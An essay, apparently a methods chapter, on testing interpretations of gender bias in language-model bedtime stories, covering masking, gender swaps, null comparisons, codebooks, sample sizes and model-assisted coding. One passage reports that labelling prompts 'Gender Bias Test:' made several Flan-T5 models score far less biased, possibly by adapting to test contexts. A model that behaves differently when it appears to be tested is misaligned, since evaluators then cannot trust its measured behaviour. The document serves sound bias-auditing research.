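Best and Marcus (2009), in *Surface Reading*, question the assumption that a text's most important meaning is hidden. A critic who assumes this may treat a ghost in a novel as a sign of a homosexuality that the novel can't openly depict. Best and Marcus recommend paying more attention to what is plainly there. Critics had often read friendships between women in Victorian novels as a cover for desire, and assumed that a marriage at the end pushes the friends aside. Marcus took these relationships simply as friendships and found that the friends usually stay central to the plot. Read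 just as plainly, Mina's story is about a child who gets lost in fog and an uncle who goes out to find her.

Felski (2011), in *Suspicious Minds*, says that suspicion can also be enjoyable, partly because building a detective plot is satisfying. Felski (2015), in *The Limits of Critique*, describes the critic as a detective who identifies a crime, supplies a motive and tracks down the guilty party. She notes that climate-change sceptics also look for hidden motives behind scientific data, so a suspicious attitude doesn't make an argument rigorous. She doesn't want critics to give up suspicion, but she calls critique one way of reading among others, "finite, limited, and fallible" (quoted in *Critique and Critical Making*, 2020).

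The American critic E. D. Hirsch proposed a standard for catching such errors in *Validity in Interpretation* (1967). Interpretation begins with a guess, which the critic then has to validate. *The Hermeneutics of Postmodernity* quotes his view that an interpretive hypothesis is "ultimately a probability judgment that is supported by evidence". When two interpretations conflict, the critic should look for evidence that is likely if one is right and unlikely if the other is, as a scientist designs an experiment to decide between two hypotheses.

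Hirsch also wanted critics to judge a text against the narrowest class it belongs to. Women live longer than men on average, but that is a poor guide to whether a woman with lung cancer will outlive a man who runs marathons. Likewise, stories about children who go boating alone may be a better guide to Mina's story than stories about girls in general. If nearly all the boating stories end with a promise to be careful, whether the child is a girl or a boy, Mina's promise is weak evidence of sexism.

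For Hirsch, the correct interpretation was the one the author meant. That standard is awkward for text from a language model, but his reasoning about probability works without it. Fish (1976) takes the alternative position in *Interpreting the Variorum*, where he wrote that his theory relieved him of "the obligation to be right" and required only that he be interesting. Someone who accuses a company's model of bias can't adopt that position.

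### What the defenders reply

In *A Few Lies*, Kurnick (2020) argues that Sedgwick, Best and Marcus, and Felski offer unflattering portraits of critics more than new ways to interpret texts. He concedes that interpreters bring their own fantasies to a text, but he says their interpretations can still be debated rationally and held to standards of evidence.

Felski makes fun of the word "critique", hearing machine-gun fire in its consonants and a "terse thud" in its vowels. Kurnick points out that "bikini" has the same vowels, and nobody hears a thud there. He recognises that Felski was joking, but his reply is a good model for refuting a serious reading because it gives a case with the same feature but without the supposed meaning.

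Suspicious readers may also be right. Sedgwick wrote that her main reasons for questioning paranoid reading had nothing to do with whether its suspicions were false. Some other objections concern usefulness. According to *Soft Eyes*, a Marxist response to surface reading, many people who want to move beyond suspicion think that exposing hidden ideology no longer achieves much politically, which could be true even when the reading is accurate.

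*The Hermeneutics of Suspicion* (2005) treats Marx, Nietzsche and Freud as proposing causes for people's conscious beliefs. If a suspicious reading of model stories is also a causal claim, that the child's gender changes what the model writes, researchers can test it.

### Hiding the characters' genders

The most direct check on a reader's expectations is to hide the information that would trigger them. Here is the start of Mina's story with the genders masked:

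> Robin decided to row to the island, where a lost lamb was crying. Robin was brave, but fog came down. From the pier, a relative saw Robin's boat drifting in circles.

The uncle has to become "a relative", because readers might guess the child's gender from his.

Suppose a researcher masks 100 stories, 50 originally about girls and 50 about boys, and asks a reader to guess which were which:

| | Guessed "girl" | Guessed "boy" |
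|---|---|---|
| Originally a girl | 35 | 15 |
| Originally a boy | 23 | 27 |

The reader gets 62 of the 100 stories right. Random guessing would average 50, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so 62 is 2.4 standard deviations above chance. Guessing would do this well about once in 95 attempts. The reader recognises 70% of the girls but only 54% of the boys, so the girls' stories may be more stereotyped, although part of that gap comes from a general tendency to answer "girl". Adding nine more readers would show whether other people can do it too, but the sample would still be only 100 stories.

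The baseline is 50% only because half the stories were about girls. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) reports a similar test with software as the reader. The researchers took letters for applicants to a medical residency programme, made all the names and pronouns female, and trained language models to work out each applicant's real gender. The models were right 63% of the time, and still 60% after the researchers removed the most revealing words. But if 60% of a set of applicants are men, a program that always answers "man" will also be right 60% of the time. The average F1 score, which weights both genders equally, was lower, at 57%.

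Masking can't remove every clue. A pony or a football may reveal a child's gender, and so may the people a character spends time with. *Computational Analysis of Gender Depiction in the Comedias of Calderón* (2024) describes a program that guessed the gender of characters in seventeenth-century Spanish plays from their lines. Its main clues came from how characters interact, including whether they are talking to someone of their own gender. Changing a character's name would leave most of those clues in place. A researcher who kept masking until nobody could guess the gender would also delete the evidence of bias, because the plot itself is one of the clues.

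A correct guess shows that the stories differ in a way that readers associate with gender. It doesn't show that the difference is bad, and a reader who guessed from the ponies hasn't confirmed that any story treats courage as a mistake. If readers can't guess correctly, the stories may still differ in a way that doesn't match any stereotype those readers know.

It is therefore better to test the interpretation itself. The reader gets the same masked stories and answers the question "Does the ending treat setting out alone as a mistake?" Suppose the answer is yes for 22 of the girls' stories and 9 of the boys'. Chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in a hundred. If the reader also records a guess about gender after each story, the researcher can check whether the gap persists in stories where the guess was wrong. If it does, the reader's expectations about girls can't have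 caused it.

### Swapping the genders

A researcher can also swap the genders instead of hiding them, so that a boy drifts in circles while his aunt rows out to rescue him, and a girl steers home by the sound of a bell. If readers call the rescued girl passive and the rescued boy sensible in otherwise identical text, the difference comes from the readers.

That isn't always a mistake. Readers know many older stories in which men rescue women, and an identical scene about a boy doesn't bring them to mind, so a feminist critic could reasonably say that the two scenes have different meanings. But the critic should still describe the events in the same way. If Mina's skill plays no part in how her story ends, then a boy's skill plays no part in the same story about him, whatever significance the critic gives to that.

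Swapping words in a finished story tests readers. To test the model, the researcher has to change the gender in the prompt, as Muthukumarana and colleagues did with their matched pairs. This rules out the fog, the lamb or any other part of the request as the cause of the rescue.

### Comparing stories when nothing relevant has changed

Any two stories differ, and a close reader is good at finding significance in the differences. A null comparison measures how much significance a reader finds when gender can't be the explanation. Without telling the readers, the researcher mixes in pairs of stories that were both written for daughters, or pairs in which only a neutral name has changed.

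Suppose readers report a clear difference in agency in 20 of 50 daughter–son pairs and in 18 of 50 daughter–daughter pairs. The first count is then weak evidence of gender bias, because readers find nearly as many differences when the gender is the same. The direction of the differences can still be informative. If the son has more agency in 17 of the 20, that is good evidence of bias, because ordinary variation would favour each side about equally often.

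Ghanbari Haez and Dragoni included a null comparison in their study of people who share work. Besides adding genders, they swapped the two characters' gender-neutral names, and they measured how much each change affected the content and tone of the answers. In Llama 3.1's answers, adding gender made the tone more negative by 0.0068 on average, compared with 0.0008 for swapping neutral names. Both changes are tiny, but the first is about eight times as large.

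Individual answers were less consistent. For both Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5, the largest drop in tone in any comparison came when one neutral name replaced another. A critic who closely read such a pair could have made a persuasive case for bias, even though gender had nothing to do with the drop.

### Would people have written the same story?

Giving the same prompt to human writers tests whether a pattern is unique to models. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) pairs stories from a Reddit writing forum with GPT-3.5 stories written from the same prompts. In both sets, the language about female protagonists was more pleasant, less energetic and less suggestive of control than the language about male ones. It also focused more on appearance and less on intellect. GPT-3.5 apparently picked up this bias from human writing, though that doesn't excuse it.

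The same dataset shows why comparing only the heroines would be a mistake. GPT-3.5's characters were generally more in control than the human writers' characters, so its heroines could look strong beside the human writers' heroines and still have less control than its own heroes. The useful comparison is the size of the gap between women and men in each set. Models can also have a larger gap than people do, as Finkley and colleagues found with female animals.

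A human baseline can also reveal model habits that have nothing to do with gender. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) compared characters in human stories with characters written by models of eight sizes from four families. Most of the human stories left something about their characters unresolved, while the models were more likely to give characters a definite conclusion. Mina's promise never to go out alone again is one such conclusion, so a reader who took it as a way of silencing her might be noticing the model's general tendency to resolve its characters' stories.

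### Deciding in advance what would count against a reading

A reader who decides what counts as evidence after reading the stories can fit almost anything into the pattern, as Raffini and colleagues arguably did when they took a heroine's failed rescue of a man as a sign of bias. To prevent this, readers can write down a rule before they see the stories. For the reading of Mina's story, it might be:

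- A story supports the reading if the child gives up going out alone, or if an adult disapproves of the trip.
- A story counts against it if the child plans another trip or earns praise for this one.
- The reading fails if girls' stories support it no more often than boys' stories do.

The last line matters most because it requires the critic to check the heroes too. The drawback of a fixed rule is that close readers often notice the most interesting thing only after they start reading. They can use one batch of stories to find an interpretation and a fresh batch to test it.

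Readers should then look for the stories that fit the reading worst. *Computational Analysis of Gender Depiction in the Comedias of Calderón* examines one character, Rosaura, more closely and finds a complex portrayal that a single pattern couldn't describe. Some contrary cases will be exceptions to a real tendency, but others will show that readers misidentified the pattern, for instance if girls who go out with a dog get as much praise as boys because the stories disapprove of being alone. The search works better if someone who doubts the reading does it.

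A doubter might be a parent worried about boys taking risks or a critic who prefers surface reading. If such readers accept the interpretation, their agreement probably doesn't come from shared training in feminist criticism, but it may come from having grown up on the same fairy tales.

### Small changes to the prompt

The results of all these tests may depend on how the prompt is worded. Gao and Kreiss gave six open models sentences such as "There is a person with a moustache" and measured how likely each model was to continue with "he", "she" or "they". They varied whether the prompt contained an instruction and whether it mentioned gender. For most models, these changes moved about half the probability from one pronoun to another. Mentioning gender generally had more effect than adding an instruction.

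They then repeated two published bias tests with slightly altered prompts. One test asks a model questions such as whether women or men prefer to study a subject. A positive score means that the answers lean towards the stereotype. Gao and Kreiss put the words "Gender Bias Test:" in front of each question and got these scores from four sizes of Google's Flan-T5:

| Model | First question set: original | First set: with label | Second question set: original | Second set: with label |
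|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Large | 0.42 | −0.10 | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| XL | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| XXL | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.17 |

Three words eliminated most of the measured bias and reversed it in one model. The answers also became less varied, so some of the models may have started giving the same answer to nearly every question. That would bring the score towards zero without making the models fairer.

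A model trained on text about bias tests could learn that "they" is common in such contexts, and that alone would explain the shift. Gao and Kreiss don't claim that the models were aware of being tested.

They studied pronouns and short answers from older models, so plots may not change as easily. But Masoudian and colleagues found that the balance of male and female terms in stories depended on which trait the prompt requested. Using the same wording for both prompts in a matched pair doesn't solve the problem, because the gap between daughters and sons may be larger under one wording than another. "Tell my daughter a bedtime story" could produce a bigger gap than "Write a story about a girl, for a study of gender stereotypes".

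A researcher can check this by wording the request in several ways a parent might, running the full set of matched pairs with each wording, and reporting the range of results. If girls get chastened endings under only one of six wordings, the finding applies only to that wording. Gao and Kreiss recommend varying the prompts and reporting how much the results depend on them. They also suggest borrowing filler items from psychology, which for stories would mean scattering the test prompts among unrelated requests.

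### Three claims that need different evidence

"This story is sexist" can mean that the text contains a sexist assumption, that the model tends to write such stories, or that the stories change the people who read them.

A single text can be enough to support the first claim, because running the prompt another thousand times would not change what this story presupposes. The evidence is the story's wording, such as "then fetched the lamb too", and whether a rival interpretation explains that wording better. Blinding and swapping help because they show whether a reader is responding to the text or to the character's gender.

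Claims about the model's tendencies need many outputs, with matched pairs, null comparisons and several wordings. Even a perfect reading of Mina's story adds only one data point. The model could also have the tendency when the reading is poor, since the critic may have picked an unusual story.

Researchers often take the third claim for granted, but testing it requires experiments on people. Muthukumarana and colleagues motivate their study by noting that bedtime stories can shape how children see social roles, but they measured only the stories, not their effects on children. Gao and Kreiss say they did not examine how the instability they found might affect users' decisions.

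One experiment, in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), comes closer. It tested whether predictive text, which proposes the next words as someone types, changes the stories people write. In one scenario, about a president, writers who got suggestions describing a benevolent woman wrote about benevolent female presidents more often than writers who got no suggestions. The difference remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.013). Suggestions describing a threatening woman also led people to write about benevolent female presidents more often, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.047). They did not reliably increase the number of threatening ones.

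Suggestions about benevolent or threatening men didn't reliably increase the number of such men in what people wrote. Perhaps many people imagine a male president anyway, so only the suggestion of a woman makes a difference. Writers who saw a threatening woman seem to have kept her gender but changed her character, which shows that people don't simply adopt what a model suggests.

The experiment measured what people wrote while they could see the suggestions, not what they believed afterwards, and its participants were not children listening to finished stories. To test the claim about bedtime stories, researchers could randomly assign families to a few months of stories like Mina's or the same stories with the genders swapped. They could then ask the children who would be good at rowing to the island and whether they would like to try it themselves. One story would probably be too weak a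 test, since the concern is about the cumulative effect of hundreds.

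## Can close reading be extended to thousands of outputs?

Nobody can closely read 60,000 bedtime stories, but a close reader may notice something in ten of them that other people, or a program, can look for in the rest. For example, Raffini and colleagues noticed that men kept intervening to help Gemini's heroines. To find out how often this happens, someone has to turn that interpretation into a question with a fixed set of answers.

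### Turning a rescue into a code

The criterion "a man resolves the heroine's crisis" is hard to apply to Gemini's five stories. A reader may have to guess the gender of the messenger who stops one fight. It is also unclear whether the artist who helps a heroine find her courage resolves her crisis, since she presumably has to use that courage herself.

A codebook entry has to settle such cases. It should also ask a neutral question, because annotators who look for men rescuing women will guess what the researcher hopes to find, and they won't check what happens to heroes. The entry might be:

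- **Question:** Who ends the main character's crisis?
- **Definition:** The crisis is the most serious danger or obstacle the main character faces. If two seem equally serious, use the later one.
- **Answers:** The main character, another male character, another female character, or nobody/unclear.
- **Rule:** Choose the character whose action removes the danger. Advice, tools and encouragement don't count if the main character then removes it.
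- **Example:** Mina's uncle rows out and leads her home. Answer "another male character".
- **Borderline case:** Milo's aunt rings a bell, and he gets himself home by following the sound. Answer "the main character".

Annotators record the main character's gender separately, and the researcher combines the two answers afterwards. At least two people should code a fresh random sample without consulting each other, so that the researcher can calculate alpha. Suppose they agree well and produce these invented results:

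| Who ends the crisis? | 200 stories about heroines | 200 stories about heroes |
|---|---|---|
| The main character | 96 (48%) | 132 (66%) |
| Another male character | 66 (33%) | 40 (20%) |
| Another female character | 20 (10%) | 14 (7%) |
| Nobody, or unclear | 18 (9%) | 14 (7%) |

A man resolves the crisis in 33% of the heroines' stories and 20% of the heroes', a difference of 13 percentage points (95% interval about 4 to 22). This supports the original interpretation but also changes it, because the main difference is that heroines need rescuing more often, which a critic who read only the heroines' stories could not have known. When somebody else ends the crisis, that person is a man about three-quarters of the time in both groups.

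Coding also discards a lot of detail. Mina's uncle and the man who frees Lira in ChatGPT's story are both coded as "another male character", although Lira tells her rescuer that he only broke the cage. The code doesn't record that the uncle fetched the lamb "too", or that Mina promised never to go out alone again. A heroine who telephones a fireman gets the same code as one who lies unconscious until he arrives.

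More codes, such as whether the heroine objects to the rescue and whether the rescuer finishes her errand, could recover some of this. But the reading of Mina's story was an argument about how those details work together, and separate answers don't contain that argument. Annotators can at least copy the sentence they based each answer on, so a close reader can return to it.

### What a small sample can rule out

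All fifteen villains in Raffini and colleagues' stories were men. That doesn't mean these chatbots never write female villains. If a share *p* of villains were women, the chance of reading 15 stories without meeting one would be (1 − *p*)¹⁵. The largest share that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{15}=0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/15} \approx 0.18$$

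A pattern that is absent from 15 stories could still occur in up to about 18% of outputs (one-sided 95% bound). Dividing 3 by the number of stories gives a quick approximation, here 20%. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 stories without the pattern, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

The same calculation shows how many stories to read when looking for new patterns. Someone who reads 59 stories has a 95% chance of encountering at least one example of any pattern that occurs in 5% of stories, though they may not notice it. The calculation assumes that the stories are independent. Raffini and colleagues' fifteen stories were repetitive, so they probably rule out even less than the formula suggests.

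Comparing two groups takes more reading. A researcher needs about 290 stories in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 20%.

### Verbs, motives and the order of events

Researchers tried to automate parts of interpretation before language models could reliably follow instructions. One approach scores each verb by what it implies about the people involved. In 2017, Maarten Sap and colleagues published word lists that cover both power and agency. "Defeat" implies that the winner has power over the loser, while "need" implies that the person needed has power over the person who needs them. *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020) asked annotators to judge verbs in whole newspaper sentences, because context can change what a verb implies. In its example, a firefighter who rescues a boy has more power than the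 boy.

A program called Riveter combines such lists with a parser and coreference software to give each character a score. Researchers still use it, and *Framing War Across Languages* (2026) applied it to Wikipedia's accounts of wars. Neugarten (2025) tested it on 745 fan stories about Hades, the Greek god who abducts Persephone, in *Using Riveter to map gendered power dynamics in Hades/Persephone fan fiction*. Hades scored higher on power than Persephone, as he does in the myth. But mostly the same verbs changed both characters' power scores, with "know" and "pull" raising them and "kiss" and "ask" lowering them.

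Neugarten also annotated one story by hand and found that Riveter missed figurative language and some of the implicit ways characters negotiate power. Riveter's advantage is that anyone can see which verbs produced a score.

The program can also make errors because it relies on grammar. In Mina's story, it would presumably record, correctly, that "led her home" gives her uncle power over her. But "the sound led him home" has the same grammar, so the program might wrongly record that the bell has power over Milo.

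In *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference*, Huang, Brahman and colleagues (2021) tried to infer what verbs imply but don't state. One of their examples of implicit bias is a man guiding a woman into a parking space without being asked. They generated 9,796 very short stories with GPT-2 and replaced the characters' names and pronouns with labels such as "Protagonist" and "CharacterA". They then gave the sentences to COMeT, a model that makes everyday inferences about events. When Protagonist made spaghetti for CharacterA, COMeT inferred that Protagonist was friendly and that CharacterA would be grateful.

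The traits COMeT inferred for male protagonists were closer to words about intellect, and those for female protagonists were closer to words about appearance. The motives it inferred for women more often concerned family and the body, while men's concerned money, power and risk. COMeT received the sentences without names or pronouns, so these differences can't simply be a response to the word "she".

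Huang and colleagues also trained a program to predict the protagonist's gender from the inferences alone, and it was right 68% of the time. But about 64% of the protagonists with a clear gender were male, so unless the test set was balanced, always guessing "male" would have been nearly as accurate.

COMeT worked on one sentence at a time. It might infer that the driver was nervous and the man helpful, but it couldn't represent that he had solved a problem she could have solved herself. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* used COMeT alongside a parser, but that combination doesn't track the plot either.

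In *Are Fairy Tales Fair?*, Toro Isaza, Xu and colleagues (2023) used software to put the events of 278 traditional fairy tales in order and to link each verb to the character who performed the action or had it done to them. They sorted the verbs into types, such as killing, cleaning and possession, and compared how often each type involved female and male characters.

About a quarter of the event types differed significantly by gender, as did about a fifth of the pairs of consecutive events. Chance alone would produce about 13 significant differences in the 257 comparisons of single events, but there were roughly 64. The results for pairs are less reliable, because three-quarters of the pairs occurred 11 times or fewer.

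Possession events show why order matters. Female and male characters took possession of things about equally often, but the events leading up to it tended to differ. In a made-up example, a boy might take a giant's gold after killing him, while a girl picks up a coin after sweeping the floor. Counting only the possessions would miss this difference.

Some results went against the stereotype. Male characters helped others more, and female characters were 6.8 times as likely to defy an authority. Someone would have to read the endings to find out whether the fairy tales admire that defiance or punish it.

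Toro Isaza and colleagues checked their software on 188 sentences. It correctly identified the character's gender 97% of the time and the character's part in the event 87% of the time, but whether the event mattered to the plot only 73% of the time. It also relied on single verbs, and they point out that it would therefore miss a kidnapping told as one character picking up another and running away. It would also miss a rescue told as "He rowed out and led her home", because no verb in that sentence means "rescue".

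### Language models as readers

A language model can read a whole story at once, and Jaipersaud, Zhu and colleagues (*Show, Don't Tell*, 2024) tested whether this helps. They asked GPT and Claude models for 2,000 stories in which each character had a preset level of intellect, appearance and power (low, neutral or high), and told the models to convey these levels only through what the characters did. For example, a castaway who builds a boat and escapes is clever even if the story never uses the word.

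Gemini then had to recover the levels. It did best when asked directly about the whole story, worse when it first reduced the whole story to a list of traits, and worse again when it made the list from separate sentences. COMeT did worst. Asking about whole stories also held up better as the number of characters increased, but accuracy fell as the stories got longer.

The instructions were to give priority to how a character ends up, so one who starts powerful and finishes powerless scores low on power. Mina would therefore probably score low, even though she begins by deciding to row alone to an island. The verb scores and trait lists have no such rule.

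The original stories gave no genders. When Jaipersaud and colleagues added them, Gemini's accuracy in labelling power fell by about 6% for characters who became women and didn't fall for those who became men. Across all the identities they tried, including religions and races, the biggest problem was that Gemini labelled characters "neutral" who should have been "low". This is a bad mistake in an audit because it can hide the powerless heroines the auditor is looking for.

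The experiment took its "correct" answers from the instructions given to the models that wrote the stories. A model may have failed to follow an instruction, such as to portray a character as powerful, and the team checked only 100 of the stories by hand. The models also date from 2024, so current ones may well do better.

*SAGE* (2026) looks more broadly at models as literary readers. It examines whether they can evaluate classics, genre fiction and generated stories consistently, and whether their verdicts change when they rely on a work's reputation instead of its text. Consistency is useful, but a consistent model may still be repeating the same mistake.

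*From annotation to reasoning* (2026) proposes testing models with open questions such as "Why is this passage ironic?" Scholars would supply several good answers, but a model could also get credit for an interpretation none of them thought of if the text supported it. The paper also recommends longer texts, because a later scene can challenge a reading that one passage supports, as Mina's promise challenges the reading of "brave".

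In the most relevant current test for gender bias, by Muthukumarana and colleagues, GPT Astra-6 agreed only weakly with human annotators about bedtime stories. They asked it broad questions, such as which of two stories had more agency. A model might answer a narrower question, such as "Who ends the crisis?", much more accurately, but a researcher would have to check.

### Correcting a model's mistakes

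The check requires people to code a random sample of the same stories by hand. Sensitivity is how often the model flags a story that contains the pattern, and specificity is how often it does not flag a story without the pattern.

Suppose a model coder reports that a man ends the crisis in 30% of stories about heroines. On the hand-read sample, its sensitivity is 0.70 and its specificity is 0.90, so it misses 30% of the real cases and wrongly flags 10% of the other stories. If the true rate is *r*, then:

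$$0.30 = 0.70\,r + 0.10\,(1-r)$$

$$r = \frac{0.30-0.10}{0.70-0.10} = 0.33$$

The corrected rate is 33%. In 1,000 stories, about 333 would contain the pattern. The model would flag 233 of those and 67 of the other 667, or 300 in total.

The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel, but they often won't. With the same coder, a reported rate of 15% would be corrected to 8%, and one of 50% to 67%.

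Rare patterns are the hardest. If only 2% of stories contained the pattern, this coder would flag about 11% of all stories, and seven out of eight flags would be wrong. The coder could still be useful for finding examples if someone reads the flagged stories.

The precision of the corrected rate also depends heavily on how many stories people have read. Suppose the model codes 5,000 stories and people hand-code a random 200 of them to measure its errors. The corrected rate of 33% then has a 95% interval of about 25% to 42%. The 200 hand-coded stories alone would give a narrower interval, about 27% to 40%. Combining the two estimates narrows it to about 28% to 39%. The model's 5,000 codes therefore add roughly as much precision as reading another 115 stories, and a more accurate model would add more.

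Coding errors that differ by gender can make stories look biased when they are not. For example, a man might end the crisis in a third of stories about heroines and a third of stories about heroes. If the coder has the error rates above for heroes but tends to code heroines as needing help, its sensitivity for heroines might be 0.85 and its specificity only 0.80. It would then report 30% for heroes and 42% for heroines. Researchers can avoid this by hand-coding enough stories of each kind and correcting the two rates separately.

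### Looking for patterns nobody expected

A model coder can only find what its codebook describes. In *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026) tried to discover associations without choosing them in advance. They paired female and male characters in 87 places, such as a school, and asked for stories of up to ten sentences. This produced 8,700 stories about gender for each version of the prompt.

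Another language model listed each character's main traits and split compound descriptions into simple ones. Software then merged phrases with similar meanings, such as "engages in friendly banter" and "participates in friendly banter". Pan and colleagues kept a trait if it was more common for one gender in a given kind of place and the difference was statistically significant. They removed traits that belong to a gender by definition, such as "female".

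For Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, this left 277 associations with women and 167 with men. The strongest associations included nervous women in legal and policy settings, anxious women in healthcare settings, and men in healthcare settings who support a friend. When Pan and colleagues prompted the model for stories with difficulties and conflict, the totals rose to 524 and 329. They added this prompt because the ordinary stories were so consistently positive.

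An anxious woman and a supportive man in the same clinic could be another version of the rescue, but the method lists the two traits separately. Someone has to read the stories to find out whether the traits appear in the same ones, whether the woman is the friend he supports, and whether she would have managed without him.

The method may also discard the rescue. The model was told to rely on explicit evidence and leave out actions that belong to a single scene. It will probably list that a man supports a friend throughout the story, but it might omit that a man appears in the last paragraph and ends the danger. In a hand check of 50 stories, the model found 99% of the traits it should have listed, and 93% of those it listed were correct. These figures are excellent, but they measure only how well the model found explicit traits.

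### Letting software choose what to read

Software can also select texts for people to read closely. In *Crime and Relationship*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2020) did this with English and Swedish news and with English writing from LGBTQ+ publications and forums. They used a topic model, as Lucy and Bamman did, but built three of its fifteen topics around masculine, feminine and neutral words. For each of these three topics, they looked at the top words and then read the 50 articles that matched it best.

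Reading the English news articles showed a large difference between the masculine and neutral topics, whose word lists had looked equally neutral. Only 6% of articles in the neutral topic were about a particular person, and many were horoscopes or advice columns. In the masculine topic, 86% were about particular people, nearly all of them men. The masculine words had looked general because the men appeared in varied stories, from sport to lottery wins.

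About half of the masculine articles involved violence or injury, and some were about men rescuing women from fires or abusive partners. The only woman at the centre of an article in that group had saved herself and her child from a house fire. A reader looking for rescues should record her too, as a counterexample.

Reading also exposed faults in the collection. Fifteen of the top 50 articles in the masculine topic were in Italian. In the Swedish news, the same few celebrities appeared repeatedly in the feminine topic.

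Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2024), in *We Don't Talk About That*, applied the same approach to texts by Llama 2 and the Swedish model GPT-SW3. They read the top 25 texts for each gendered topic and asked what objects, places and activities appeared, how the texts described people and their bodies, which plots recurred and which stereotypes the texts used.

The word lists linked women to emotions in Llama's texts, and reading showed that these emotions differed between women. Trans women worried about harassment and acceptance, while other women worried about things such as presentations at work. Counting the word "anxious" would not reveal this difference. Most of the texts in the masculine topic were about weddings and parties, and they typically described the bride's looks but not the groom's. Someone who saw only the words might have concluded that Llama associates men with beauty.

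The wedding finding may not be reliable, though. When Devinney and colleagues trained three topic models on the same collection of English texts, the masculine topic was about travel in two of them and parties in the third. The topics probably reflected the subjects of the prompts more than the characters' genders.

In a separate part of the study, they counted answers to questions that required reading. They collected GPT-SW3's stories about violence and asked whether the main character was the victim or the perpetrator. Excluding stories in which both parties were explicitly of the same race, the main character was the perpetrator in 78 of 93 stories about Black people, 60 of 93 about white people and 31 of 45 about Arab people. They found the stories by searching for words like "knife", but people had to read them to identify the perpetrator.

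Percentages from the top 25 or 50 texts don't apply to the whole collection, because the software chose the most extreme examples. It also chose them by vocabulary, so it will tend to miss bias that doesn't affect which words are used. Mina's and Milo's stories use nearly the same words apart from the gendered ones, so only those would make a topic model pick out hers. Readers therefore need to read a random sample as well.

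### A workable audit

Here is one way to divide the work for an audit of 10,000 bedtime stories, half for daughters and half for sons:

| Who | What they do | How many stories |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | States what would count as bias, and generates matched pairs using several wordings of the request | 10,000 |
| Software | Counts characters, pronouns and listed words | All 10,000 |
| Close readers | Read separately and write down their interpretations, with quotations | 60 at random, plus 20 that the counts or a topic model pick out |
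| Close readers and a sceptic | Turn the most promising interpretations into codebook entries, and decide what would count against each | 40 new ones for practice |
| Trained annotators | Apply the codebook without being told what the researcher expects | 600 new ones at random, 300 for each gender |
| Model coder, if needed | Applies the same codebook, after which the researcher corrects the rates separately for each gender | The rest |
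| Close readers | Reread the deciding passages and the cases that don't fit, and check that each code still captures what they meant | About 40 |

The readers' random sample is large enough that they will probably see any pattern that occurs in at least 5% of the stories. The annotators' sample is large enough to detect a difference of about ten percentage points between daughters and sons. If it takes three minutes to read and code a 200-word story, each annotator needs 30 hours.

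An audit of one model and a few patterns may require so little reading that people can code the outputs without a model's help. Automated coding is more attractive when an audit covers dozens of models or languages, but its error rates may differ for each of them, so people will have to read a sample from every one.
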